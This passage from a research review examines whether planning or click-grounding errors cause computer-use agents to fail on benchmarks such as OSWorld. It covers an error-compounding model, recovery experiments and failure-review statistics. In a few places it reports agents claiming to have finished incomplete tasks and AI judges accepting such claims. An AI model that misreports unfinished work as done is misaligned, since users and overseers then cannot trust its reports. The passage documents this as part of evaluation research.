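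These wrong clicks can do damage. Zhang and colleagues observed that when a trained grounding model misses, it usually hits another working control and rarely blank space. In their example, a model clicks the cross that closes the window instead of a calculator's similar multiplication sign, and the program shuts. They report that attempts to have another model check each click had limited success and took extra time.

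If the model picks different points in the full view and the zoomed view, that is a partial warning of a miss. In Phoulady and Phoulady's tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, Indeed-UI's zoomed answer was wrong in 40.3% of the cases where its two points differed too much, and in 9.8% of the others. But half of GroundCascade's remaining errors came from cases where the two points agreed. A model that misunderstands the description can make the same mistake in both views. Every target in this test was visible, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a missing one.

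Developers have started to train models to refuse impossible requests. *GroundGUI* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes refusal examples, although they are given only a fifth of their normal weight in the second of two training passes. UI-Venus-2's largest model scored 80.1% on VenusBench-GD, but that score combines impossible and ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses correctly.

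Refusals also complicate comparisons of recent OSWorld-G scores:

| System | Reported score | Correct answers | Items counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 79.1% | about 446 | probably all 564 |
| GroundAnything | 81.2% | about 458 | probably all 564 |
| GroundCascade | 88.4% | 451 | 510 with a visible target |

The three systems are too close to rank. GroundCascade's score looks much higher than the others, but it would be 80.0% if the system had to answer all 564 items and failed every one that should be refused. The three may also not have all used the same version of the instructions. A model that never refuses can't score above 90.4% on the full set.

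### How much planning is in a grounding test?

ScreenSpot-Pro's instructions leave the model some planning to do. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the description they gave to the same grounding model, a four-billion-parameter version of Phi-Ground.

The researchers first tested the model on 1,534 items using the benchmark's own short instructions, and it solved 583. For the 951 it failed, OpenAI's o4-mini acted as planner and wrote a more detailed description from the screenshot and the instruction. For those still unsolved, o4-mini wrote another description after seeing the correct answer marked on the screen, and human experts corrected its mistakes. The researchers then repeated this last stage seven times with different wording.

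| What solved the item, or why it stayed unsolved | Items | Share of the 951 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A planner's description ("planning omission") | 292 | 30.7% |
| A description based on the correct answer ("planning error") | 236 | 24.8% |
| Different wording of similar quality | 88 | 9.3% |
| Unsolved, with text in an unfamiliar language nearby | 117 | 12.3% |
| Unsolved for other reasons | 218 | 22.9% |

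In one planning omission, the model had to click a box for entering a keyword but clicked the word "keyword" beside it. It found the right place once o4-mini described a white rectangle. In one planning error, o4-mini's plan located a button at the upper right, its usual place, but the button was in the middle of the screen because two pages were open side by side.

More than half of the failures on a test meant to measure grounding disappeared when the model received better text. The grounding model solved 38% of items with the original instructions, and 72% when counting items it solved with either the original instruction or one of the first two kinds of improved description. No planner took part in the first stage, so the omissions aren't planner mistakes. A corrected description solved 36% of the 659 items that failed even with o4-mini's help, which is the better estimate of how often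 the planner was at fault in this setup.

These shares probably overstate the role of planning. Each stage retried only the failures, so it counted the items that a new description fixed but not those it would have made fail. The first two stages together solved 57% of the items, but the same model scored 51.5% with o4-mini's descriptions for every item. Some fixes may also have been luck, since seven more attempts with descriptions of similar quality solved another 88 items.

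Phi-Ground is also unusual because Zhang's team trained it on long, detailed descriptions, which puts it at a disadvantage with short instructions. Other models improved less with o4-mini. UGround-V1-7B rose from 31.1% to 32.5%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 42.6% to 48.8%. The exact proportions therefore apply only to Phi-Ground paired with o4-mini.

The finding still affects how to interpret frontier models' scores, because a general model that answers ScreenSpot-Pro's short instructions directly has to choose the element as well as locate it. Some of the rise from 0.8% to 92.7% probably comes from better knowledge of professional software, which the planner would supply in a planner-executor agent.

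## How do errors in single steps turn into failed tasks?

Most tasks take several steps, and the success rate measures only the final result. An agent that gets 92% of its steps right will therefore fail more than half of its ten-step tasks, unless it can recover from its mistakes.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers don't come from measured runs.

Suppose a task takes n steps. At each step, the planner chooses a correct action and describes the correct element with probability p. The grounding model then clicks the right point with probability g. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, the chance of success is:

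success = (p × g)ⁿ

With p = 0.95 and g = 0.97, the agent completes about 44% of ten-step tasks. The table shows how much each improvement would add.

| Change | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.95, g = 0.97) | 44% | 19% |
| Half as many grounding errors (g = 0.985) | 51% | 26% |
| Half as many planning errors (p = 0.975) | 57% | 33% |
| Perfect clicking (g = 1) | 60% | 36% |
| Perfect planning (p = 1) | 74% | 54% |

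p and g affect task success only through their product, so the same relative gain in either one helps equally. Raising either by 1% of its value multiplies the success rate on a ten-step task by 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10. But p is lower, so it has more room to improve. It can rise by 5.3% before it reaches 1, while g can rise by only 3.1%.

The weaker part varies between agents. If g were 0.85, the agent would complete 12% of ten-step tasks. Perfect planning would raise that to only 20%, while perfect clicking would raise it to 60%. Perfect planning therefore adds 30 percentage points with the good grounding model but 8 with the poor one. This is one way researchers who tested different pairs of models could reach opposite conclusions about the bottleneck.

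The value of g also matters less when some steps don't need pointing. If only six of the ten steps need a click, success in the original example rises from 44% to 50%, and planning errors cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for AI agents in general. In this model, a task's length is the time a person would need for it, and the risk of failure per minute is constant. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, as in the table.

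### Noticing a missed click

The simple model is too pessimistic about clicks, because an agent can often see that one has missed and try again. Let r be the probability that the agent notices a miss and is still in a position to retry. It hits the target on the first attempt with probability g, on the second with probability (1 − g)r × g, and so on. Adding up all the attempts gives an effective g:

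g′ = g / (1 − (1 − g)r)

With r = 0.8, g rises from 0.97 to about 0.994, and the success rate on a ten-step task rises from 44% to 56%. Perfect clicking would raise it only to 60%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from planning.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether 0.8 is realistic, using a test built from real failures on OSWorld. Human experts found the step where each run went wrong. The researchers then replayed the run past that point and let an agent take over, with the bad steps in its history.

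One of the tested agents used GPT-5.1 as the planner and Jedi-7B as the grounding model. It completed 55.8% of the tasks when it took over after a replay of correct steps only. Its success rate fell to 44.2% (about 79% of that rate) when the replay included the mistake and one further step, and to 29.1% (about 52%) when it included the mistake and five further steps.

The 79% is close to the assumed r but measures something slightly different. The test mixes planning errors with missed clicks, and an agent that starts from correct steps can still make the original mistake, which makes the mistake look less harmful than it is. The drop between one and five further steps is more informative because it shows that errors become harder to repair when the agent continues without noticing them.

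Whether an agent notices an error seems to depend mainly on the planner. Bu and colleagues checked whether an agent's first thought after taking over recognised the earlier error. GPT-5.1 recognised it 33.9% of the time when it did its own clicking and 34.6% of the time when Jedi-7B did the clicking. The best model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, reached 65.4%. An agent could still notice the error later, so these figures are probably lower than the r in the formula. But if r were 0.35, success in the example would be 49% instead of 56%. *AndroidReality* (2026) attributes a similar weakness in phone agents to the lack of an explicit check between actions.

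### Why retries don't fix a wrong belief

A missed click usually leaves evidence, such as an expected menu that doesn't open, but when the planner misunderstands the interface, the screen can still change exactly as it predicted. For example, a planner that mistakes "Power Saver" for the switch that controls screen dimming will turn it on, see the predicted change, and report that the task is finished. If it tries again, it will probably make the same choice because nothing has corrected the mistake.

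Bu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows how often, on average, five agents completed the task after different kinds of mistake.

| Mistake in the replayed run | Later success |
|---|---|
| Typed the wrong text | 45.4% |
| Used the wrong element although the right one was available | 43.1% |
| Took an action that had no effect | 42.6% |
| Chose the right action but missed the target | 35.2% |
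| Skipped a necessary step | 28.6% |
| Entered or selected a wrong value | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood the goal | 16.7% |
| Worked on the wrong file, cells or slide | 12.7% |
| Didn't realise that the task was finished or impossible | 11.1% |

Some of these categories are small (the last has only 13 cases), but overall, agents recovered more often from slips in carrying out a step than from mistakes about what the task required.

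In the simple model, task success depends heavily on how often the planner corrects its own errors. Suppose r stays at 0.8 for missed clicks. If r is also 0.8 for planning errors, success on ten steps reaches 85%. If r is 0.2 for planning errors, success reaches only 62%.

Retrying a click can also fail, because a grounding model that receives the same description and almost the same screenshot will probably return almost the same point. The formula applies only if each attempt has an independent chance of success, so the planner has to change something between attempts, such as the description or the method.

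### Where the model breaks down

Some actions, such as sending an email or overwriting a file, are irreversible, so noticing the mistake doesn't help and r is effectively zero. Less drastic errors can also be hard to undo. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes form-filling and web tasks in which one wrong action stops the agent from getting back to a usable state, and going back a single step may not be enough.

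Steps also differ in difficulty. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 30.5% of the time, the average is the same 92% as before, but task success falls from 44% to 28%. Perfecting the nine easy steps would raise it only to 30.5%. Real tasks seem to have hard spots like this. *GUITAR* (2026) maps agents' runs as a graph of screens and the moves between them. On instructions with several conditions, errors were concentrated on particular moves, which were the same across different runs and agents.

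Differences in difficulty between tasks raise the average success rate. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 85.3% on the other half. It then completes 55% of ten-step tasks and 43% of twenty-step tasks, compared with 44% and 19% in the simple model. Most of the twenty-step tasks it completes are from the easier half.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord once assumed a constant failure rate but has since concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't show that the rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

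The length of a task may also change p. Zhao gave two open-weight reasoning models a synthetic task in which each step could be checked. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. The same could happen in GUI tasks, which Zhao didn't test, because a GUI planner also has to handle more history as a task gets longer.

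Errors aren't independent. An incorrect assumption can make every later step wrong, and a bad click can put the agent on a screen it can't interpret.

### One error leads to another

Agashe, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Agent S*, examined whether earlier errors caused later ones when their first desktop agent, the predecessor of Agent S2, failed. In a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks, they found 39 "execution errors", which affected about 80% of the failed tasks. An execution error is a wrong decision during a task or a failure to adjust, such as repeating an action or drifting away from the subgoal. The researchers traced 46% of these errors to an earlier planning or grounding error. Many mistakes in a failed run therefore result from another mistake, and counting each one separately would overstate the number of independent errors.

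In one example, a user wanted a transparent background in GIMP, an image editor. The agent needed the Fuzzy Select tool, whose icon is a magic wand, but it clicked "Activity" in the corner of the desktop, which took it out of the program. It returned to GIMP, then repeated the same mistake several times. The agent could get back to GIMP after each error, but each new attempt had almost no chance of success.

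In another example, the user wanted a spreadsheet column filled with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on. The plan was to type just "1". The agent then failed to drag the corner of the cell down the column, and kept retrying. If the drag had worked, it would have filled the column with the wrong values, so the task needed both a better plan and better clicking, as the multiplication in the simple model implies.

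### What more steps can repair

Recovery uses up steps, so a low step limit can turn a repairable error into a failure. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agent S2's success rate on OSWorld rose from 27.0% with a limit of 15 steps to 34.5% with a limit of 50. Agashe and colleagues examined 29 tasks that the agent failed at the lower limit and completed at the higher one. They found four explanations:

- The agent tried several routes to an element or page.
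- It tried different ways of using the same element or page.
- It corrected a small error or omission from an earlier subgoal while working on a later one.
- The task needed more than 15 steps even if done perfectly.

The first two were the most common. Only the last concerns the length of the task. The other three are forms of recovery, and they also combine planning and execution, since the agent has to choose a different route or method before trying it.

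Some of the 29 successes could be luck, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But if they come from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs, luck probably explains few of them. Luck should turn some successes into failures as well as some failures into successes, and with a net gain of about 27 tasks, only about two successes can have become failures. The agent still failed about 65% of tasks with 50 steps available.

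### What a person can repair

Letting a person step in is another way to test whether a failed run was recoverable. *Plover* reports such a test on 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier published runs. Working alone, the Plover agent failed or only partly succeeded on 26 of them. The researchers then reran those 26 with help from one of the paper's authors, who could write a sentence or two of guidance, mark something on the screenshot or edit the plan. A typical hint was to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list.

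With an average of about two interventions per task, 17 of the 26 tasks became full successes, six became partial successes, and three still failed. Most of the errors were local, such as choosing the wrong one of two similar menus or misreading a dialog box, and a short correction was enough to fix them.

Most of the tasks that nobody could rescue began with a bad plan. In 12 of the 26 runs, the agent had gradually drifted away from the task. Four of these were compound failures, in which a planning error had spread through several dependent steps. Help failed in two of those four runs, but in only one of the other 22. These numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Correcting the next step does not undo what a wrong plan has already done to the document, the agent's history and the current screen.

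The overall recovery rate probably overstates the benefit of human help. The person helping knew the system well, and the researchers describe the result as an upper bound. They also didn't report a comparison in which the agent retried the 26 tasks without help. The Plover agent had already completed 12 of the original 38 tasks by itself, although Claude had failed them before, so a second attempt might have succeeded on some of the others too.

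### The same task, run again

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much results change between attempts at the same task. They ran Agent S3, a successor to Agent S2, ten times on each OSWorld task with GPT-5 as the planner. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, therefore, the same agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

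In a separate set of three runs per task, the average success rate was 57.6%, and the agent passed 45.4% of tasks all three times. If every task had the same 57.6% chance of success, the agent would have passed only about 19% of them all three times. Tasks therefore differ widely in difficulty for this agent, as in the example with easy and hard tasks.

Removing randomness from the model's word choice didn't reliably reduce failures. With the most deterministic settings, two smaller models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, passed more tasks three times in a row, while Qwen passed fewer. Small differences on the screen also matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

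Clearer instructions and better feedback had larger effects. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent passed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Instructions that state what counts as success | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, with news only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
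| Up to five retries, with feedback on what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Comparing the last two rows directly tests the point about wrong beliefs. In both, the agent gets the same number of retries and is told when it has failed, so it doesn't have to notice the failure itself. Every agent did better when it was also told what was wrong. Agents would seldom get such good feedback in practice, because it came from a language model that played the user and had information about the benchmark's checks.

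Retries within a run also seem less useful than fresh starts. With up to five bare retries, GPT-5's average success rate was 64.5%, while it solved 78% of tasks at least once in ten separate runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the retries allowed at most six attempts rather than ten, but the result fits the idea that an agent carries its misunderstanding, or the effects of its earlier mistakes, into the next attempt.

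The improvement from clearer instructions shows that some apparent planning errors are wrong guesses about what the user meant. In one OSWorld task, the agent must use Google Scholar to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. The original instruction doesn't specify which of his papers and links belong in the row, but the check requires an exact match. When these details were added to the instruction, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

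Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to the agent choosing different strategies on different runs, but they don't count the steps at which runs diverge. Coding agents' runs often diverge very early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same model, at its most deterministic setting, that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched the code more widely and solved the task.

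In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense task and 0.10 in another. The paper traces such swings to a few decisions about which application to open first, how to interpret an ambiguous form field, and whether to retry a failed operation or move on. In a planner-executor agent that uses a plain grounding model, the planner would make all of these decisions.

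## When failed runs are examined, is planning or grounding to blame?

Most reviews of failed runs since late 2024 have found more planning errors than grounding errors. But the first large review found mostly missed clicks, as did a 2026 review of one set of web tasks. The results conflict partly because the agents and software differ, and partly because researchers sort and count errors differently.

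### The early reviews

In 2024 Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures of GPT-4V agents on OSWorld. The most common error was an inaccurate mouse click, which occurred in more than 75% of the failures. The agents often wrote a correct, detailed plan in the comments of their code and then clicked in the wrong place. After a missed click, some agents kept clicking until they ran out of steps, while others opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and couldn't get back.

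This is no surprise, given how badly GPT-4V did on pointing tests at the time. But it doesn't show that the planning was good enough. The 75% includes every run with a bad click, whatever else went wrong in it. Xie's team also describe agents that lacked knowledge of the software. One that had to reduce brightness in GIMP couldn't identify the right menu and tried things at random until it reached the step limit.

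In the same paper, GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks when it saw only screenshots and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree, which listed the elements' names and positions. The success rate more than doubled, so locating elements clearly mattered, although the names may also have helped. Even with the tree, the agent failed almost 88% of the tasks. Some of the elements it needed may have been missing from the tree, but poor planning probably explains many of these failures.

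Later in 2024, Gou and colleagues reviewed failures of SeeAct-V, which used UGround for grounding, sampling 60 at random from each section of ScreenSpot, AndroidControl and a version of Mind2Web with screenshots. Planning errors were the main cause on all three tests. On ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens, however, a considerable share were grounding errors, many of them involving icons specific to one program. UGround had learned common icons from web pages, but not program-specific ones such as the stylised dollar sign for the payment app Zelle or the two cartoon people for contacts in Outlook.

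Gou's team argue that such icons matter less in practice because most tasks use common elements. That seems reasonable for everyday phone apps but less convincing for professional software, where grounding models still missed most icons a year later.

The review examined failures at single steps, so it shows which part of the agent made a mistake, but not whether that mistake would have ruined a whole task. AndroidControl and Mind2Web are also offline tests, so the reviewers may have counted some reasonable alternatives as planning errors, although they set aside errors in the test data.

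In 2025, Agashe and colleagues returned to OSWorld with Agent S2, which had a specialised grounding model. In a sample of its failures, planning errors were the most common and grounding errors were relatively uncommon. The researchers contrast this with Xie's review and their own review of the earlier Agent S, which both found grounding to be a main cause of failure.

This is good evidence of a real change, because the tasks came from the same benchmark. The count of planning failures may be too low, because it leaves out the worker's planning errors and puts failures to recognise an impossible task in a separate category. Agent S2 had better planners than the GPT-4V agents, but planning failures made up a larger share because grounding had improved faster.

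### The 2026 reviews

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4-mini as a single-model agent on 316 OSWorld tasks and 50 tasks from WebForge, a benchmark for browser agents. An AI judge read the failed runs and could give each one several labels. On OSWorld, the labels were:

- **Cognitive failure (82.6% of runs).** The agent misunderstood the goal, chose a wrong step or stopped too early.
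- **Visual state misunderstanding (73.1%).** It misread the screen, for example by thinking that a dialog box was open.
- **Hidden operation blindness (67.1%).** It didn't find a command in a closed menu or behind a keyboard shortcut.
- **Grounding error (27.5%).** It intended the right target but missed.

In a planner-executor agent, the first three would mostly be the planner's errors. The judge's instructions define the percentages as shares of all runs, including successful ones. About a third of the failed runs therefore contained a grounding error, and nearly all contained a cognitive failure.

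On WebForge, by contrast, grounding errors were the most common kind, appearing in 70.0% of runs, while hidden operation blindness appeared in only 8.0%. Choi's team attributes this pattern to web pages that show their controls openly but pack many small targets together. The WebForge result is the strongest recent evidence that grounding can still be the larger problem. The model tested was a small version of GPT-5.4 that completed 2.0% of the tasks, so the result may not hold for better models. But the same model made far fewer grounding errors on OSWorld, so the type of interface clearly makes a difference.

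Choi and colleagues also gave the OSWorld agent screenshots from earlier runs as memory. Its success rate rose from 18.3% to 20.4% and it misunderstood tasks slightly less often, but the share of runs with a grounding error rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The researchers think the extra images distracted the model from the target. When they stored only the relevant part of each screenshot and selected the memories more carefully, grounding errors fell to 22.5% and success rose to 27.2%. In a single-model agent, information meant to help with planning can therefore increase grounding errors. A separate grounding model would avoid this problem because it wouldn't receive the memories.

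*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of runs for testing AI judges. It covers websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, with agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families. Of 1,019 runs, 579 failed. Human annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, then tagged each failure with one or more causes. They tagged 86% of the failures with a reasoning or planning error.

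That category is broad and includes bad plans, faulty logic, ignorance of the software, stopping too early and repeating actions in a loop. Missed clicks belong to a separate category, action errors. A failure could have both tags, so the 86% doesn't mean grounding played a part in only 14% of failures.

The annotators also applied a strict rule that probably increased the share of reasoning errors. They failed any run in which the agent hadn't obtained or checked its answer on the screen, even if the answer was correct. An agent that answers from memory may therefore fail even if all its clicks were accurate.

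*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 122 of them to be real failures by the agent. It sorted these into planning, execution and verification errors. A verification error means the agent stopped too early, checked its work badly or didn't notice that an action had no effect. Planning and verification errors were much more common than execution errors, which include grounding errors. In a planner-executor agent, the planner usually checks the result too, so most of these failures would point to the planner.

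The lowest share of grounding errors comes from Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*. They collected phone requests from 28 older people in China and ran 130 of them in working apps with AutoGLM, a phone agent. It failed 63. The researchers reviewed all 63 runs by hand and gave each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request, or kept trying something it couldn't do | 36 | 57% |
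| Planned badly or lost track of its progress | 21 | 33% |
| Assumed an app, account or permission that wasn't available | 4 | 6% |
| Tapped the wrong place or gave an incorrect action | 2 | 3% |

With only 63 failures, the true share of the last group could plausibly be as high as 11%, but that would still be small.

The first group of failures is large partly because of how people phrased their requests. One person said, "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," and the agent had to infer that the user wanted the volume turned up. When Zhan's team rewrote 100 of the benchmark's requests as short, clear commands, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61. Benchmarks with clearer instructions would produce fewer errors of this kind. Even without the first group, bad planning and lost progress account for 21 of the remaining 27 failures.

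| Review | Agent and test | Failures | Labelled by | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V on OSWorld | 550 | – | Missed clicks in over 75% |
| Gou and colleagues, 2024 | SeeAct-V on three offline tests | 60 per test section | People | Planning errors most common |
| Agashe and colleagues, 2025 | Agent S2 on part of OSWorld | – | – | Planning failures most common |
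| Choi and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld | At least 261 | An AI judge | Cognitive failures in 82.6% of runs, grounding errors in 27.5% |
| Choi and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini on WebForge | About 49 | An AI judge | Grounding errors in 70.0% of runs |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Agents from four model families, on web, phone and desktop | 579 | People | Reasoning or planning errors in 86% |
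| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Published runs from five benchmarks | 122 | Two AI models and two groups of people | Planning and verification errors more common than execution errors |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2026 | AutoGLM on phone requests | 63 | People | Visual or action errors the main cause in 3% |

### Different categories for the same mistake

These percentages don't measure the same thing. The next table applies three of the 2026 classification schemes to some common mistakes.

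| Mistake | Choi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends the right button but clicks beside it | Grounding | Action | Execution |
| Has a sensible aim but picks the wrong button | Cognitive or visual | Reasoning or perception | Execution |
| Forgets something from an earlier screen | No separate category | Memory | Execution |
| Says the task is finished too early | Cognitive | Reasoning and planning | Verification |
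| Repeats an action that has no effect | Cognitive or grounding | Reasoning and planning | Planning or verification |

Only the first row describes what Gou's team call a grounding error. Dong's execution group also includes choosing the wrong button, losing information between steps and using a tool incorrectly. This broader group was still the smallest of the three, so pure grounding errors must have been even less common.

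Keyboard shortcuts cause similar confusion. Choi's team describe an agent that needed to create a bookmarks folder but pressed the shortcut that shows or hides the bookmarks bar. They call this hidden operation blindness, because the agent didn't know the right command. Under Sun's definitions, a wrong shortcut can count as an action error, along with a missed click. But a better grounding model wouldn't have helped here, because the agent wasn't trying to point at anything.

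Researchers have also used the word "grounding" more loosely. Xie's team observed that Claude 3 often produced good general plans but had poor grounding. In one of their examples, it treated double-clicking as a way to select a file, when double-clicking opens the file. This report would call that a planning error, because Claude could have clicked exactly on the file and still done the wrong thing.

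*NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides execution errors into missing knowledge, failure to extract information from the screen, and operational errors, in which the agent reads the screen correctly but acts imprecisely. None of these categories covers bad plans, so even if operational errors are the largest group, that doesn't show that they outnumber planning errors. The paper's own phone agent also selects each element by an identifier, so its operational errors would rarely be clicks that missed by a few pixels.

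The comparison is fairer if it counts only cases where the agent had the right target but missed it. These misses account for about a third of failed runs for Choi's agent on OSWorld, about 70% for the same agent on WebForge, and at most 3% for AutoGLM on phones. The range is still very wide, perhaps partly because phone screens usually have fewer controls close together. The studies also count errors differently.

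### Several errors in one run

Longer runs are more likely to contain a grounding error. If an agent misses 3% of its clicks, the chance of at least one miss is about 26% in ten clicks (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and about 70% in 40. A review that counts runs with a grounding error will therefore get very different results for short and long runs, even though the grounding model is equally good in both.

Xie's 75% and Choi's 70.0% show how common missed clicks were in failed runs, but some agents may have recovered from the miss and failed for another reason. Missed clicks therefore probably caused a smaller share of the failures. The same problem can inflate the shares for planning errors. On OSWorld, Choi's judge gave the average failed run about three of the four labels, so most of the failures had no single explanation.

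Choi and colleagues also tested their agent on AgentNetBench, a set of recorded screens, and labelled each action separately. Misreading the screen was the most common problem, at 45.1%. As in other offline tests, the agent had little chance to show poor long-term planning.

Zhan's team avoided overlapping labels by choosing one main cause per run. This makes the shares add up to 100%, but it leaves out missed clicks that played a smaller part. AutoGLM may therefore have missed clicks in far more than two of its 63 failed runs.

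If a reviewer can choose only one error per failed run, that choice can determine whether the failure is attributed to planning or grounding. For example, an agent trying to open the March budget might click one row too low, open the April budget instead, then change the figures and save the file without noticing. The first serious error is a missed click, but the most visible one at the end is editing the wrong document, which looks like bad planning. Conversely, an agent may choose the wrong settings panel and then miss a tiny control there. Its last visible error is a missed click, although hitting the control wouldn't have helped.

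Dong and colleagues therefore label the earliest error that makes the run unsuccessful, even if a later one is more obvious. This rule is sensible for finding the cause, but it can be hard to apply because the reviewer has to decide whether the agent could still have recovered. In the budget example, the agent could have recovered by noticing the wrong month. A better grounding model would have opened the right file, and a better planner would have spotted the mistake, but a reviewer who can assign only one label has to blame one or the other.

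Repeated actions are particularly hard to classify. Xie's team treat repeated clicking as a result of missing the target. Under Sun's scheme, it is a reasoning and planning error. Dong's team call it a planning error if the agent can't think of another approach, but a verification error if its plan would have worked and it didn't notice that nothing had changed. Ten clicks on the same button could fit any of these explanations, and the agent's written reasoning may be the only clue.

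Unsurprisingly, labellers disagree. Dong's team gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet the same written rules and the same 150 runs, and the two models disagreed about either the verdict or the type of error in 74 of them. Two groups of people then independently labelled those 74 runs and 30 of the runs on which the models agreed. Choi's figures come from a single AI judge, so another judge might have produced quite different percentages.

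AI judges may also be biased towards finding planning errors. Sun and colleagues compared how well 27 models judged whether a run had succeeded. On the hardest runs, the judges recognised failures caused by bad reasoning more reliably than those caused by misreading the screen or acting imprecisely. Bad reasoning often shows in the agent's text, while a missed click may show only in the screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered the judges' accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points, but changing which screenshots they saw made almost no difference. These results suggest that an AI labeller could overlook some grounding errors, so Choi's figure of 27.5% may be too low, although the study didn't test how well models label causes.

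This objection doesn't apply to the OSReward labels or to Zhan's review, because people labelled those failures. Reasoning and planning problems were still very common in both.

### Failures that were scoring mistakes

Some recorded failures come from errors in the benchmark rather than from the agent. Dong and colleagues found benchmark errors in 23 of the 150 runs they audited (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its solution. In the other seven, the task was broken. Five more runs were unclear.

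| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Correct solutions rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The samples are small, so the differences between benchmarks are uncertain. For all five benchmarks combined, the reported 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0%. The OSWorld runs used the version of the benchmark corrected in 2025, so the corrections didn't remove the problem.

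The causes of failure varied. WebArena rejected an answer from an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. An AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) on another. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

The battery task shows how a scoring mistake can distort a failure review. An agent might search the settings, try several commands and give up. A reviewer who didn't know the information was missing could easily conclude that the agent had planned badly or got stuck in a loop. A similar problem arises when a correct solution is rejected. If every click worked and the reviewer still has to name a cause, planning is the obvious choice.

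Scoring mistakes probably make planning look somewhat worse than it is, but the effect is limited. Suppose a review of 100 recorded failures attributes 70 to planning and 30 to grounding. If 15 of those 70 were really scoring mistakes, 55 planning failures and 30 grounding failures would remain, and planning's share would fall from 70% to about 65%. Scoring mistakes at the rate Dong's team found couldn't explain a result as one-sided as AutoGLM's.

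That result is also somewhat uncertain because of how the runs were scored. In Zhan's online tests, an AI model decided whether each task had succeeded. The researchers checked its verdicts on AutoGLM and agreed with 93.08% of them, which leaves about nine disputed runs out of 130. Their four causes of failure don't include scoring mistakes, so any successes wrongly recorded among the 63 failures may have been classified as agent errors.

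Scoring programs can also make the opposite mistake and accept a failed run, which then never reaches a failure review. Dong's audit couldn't measure this because it included only recorded failures. Sun's tests show that AI judges often accept failed runs. Across the 27 models, wrongly accepting a failed run was about three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one, usually because the agent claimed to have finished an incomplete task. Reviews that use an AI judge to select the failures may therefore miss many cases where the agent stopped too early, and so undercount planning errors.

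Better judges may not settle every case. Even the best ones in Sun's tests differed from existing benchmarks' own checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, and either could be wrong. Three human annotators, independently judging whether each run had succeeded, were also unanimous on only 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest, and the team discarded 109 runs for remaining quality problems.

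## How much does a better grounding model help when the planner stays the same?

A better grounding model helps a lot when the old one misses almost every element the planner describes, and much less once the agent can find most of them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers kept the same planner and changed how the agent found elements on the screen.

### People as the grounding model

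In 2024 Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-4V could perform with near-perfect grounding. In this setup, called oracle grounding, GPT-4V wrote its next action in words, a person identified the page element it described, and the agent acted on that element. The person didn't correct the plan, so if GPT-4V chose the wrong button, the agent still clicked it.

On 90 live web tasks, the agent completed 46 (51.1%) when a person did the grounding. With the best automatic method, in which GPT-4V chose from a list of the page's HTML elements, it completed 34 (37.8%), so perfect grounding let it complete 12 more tasks.

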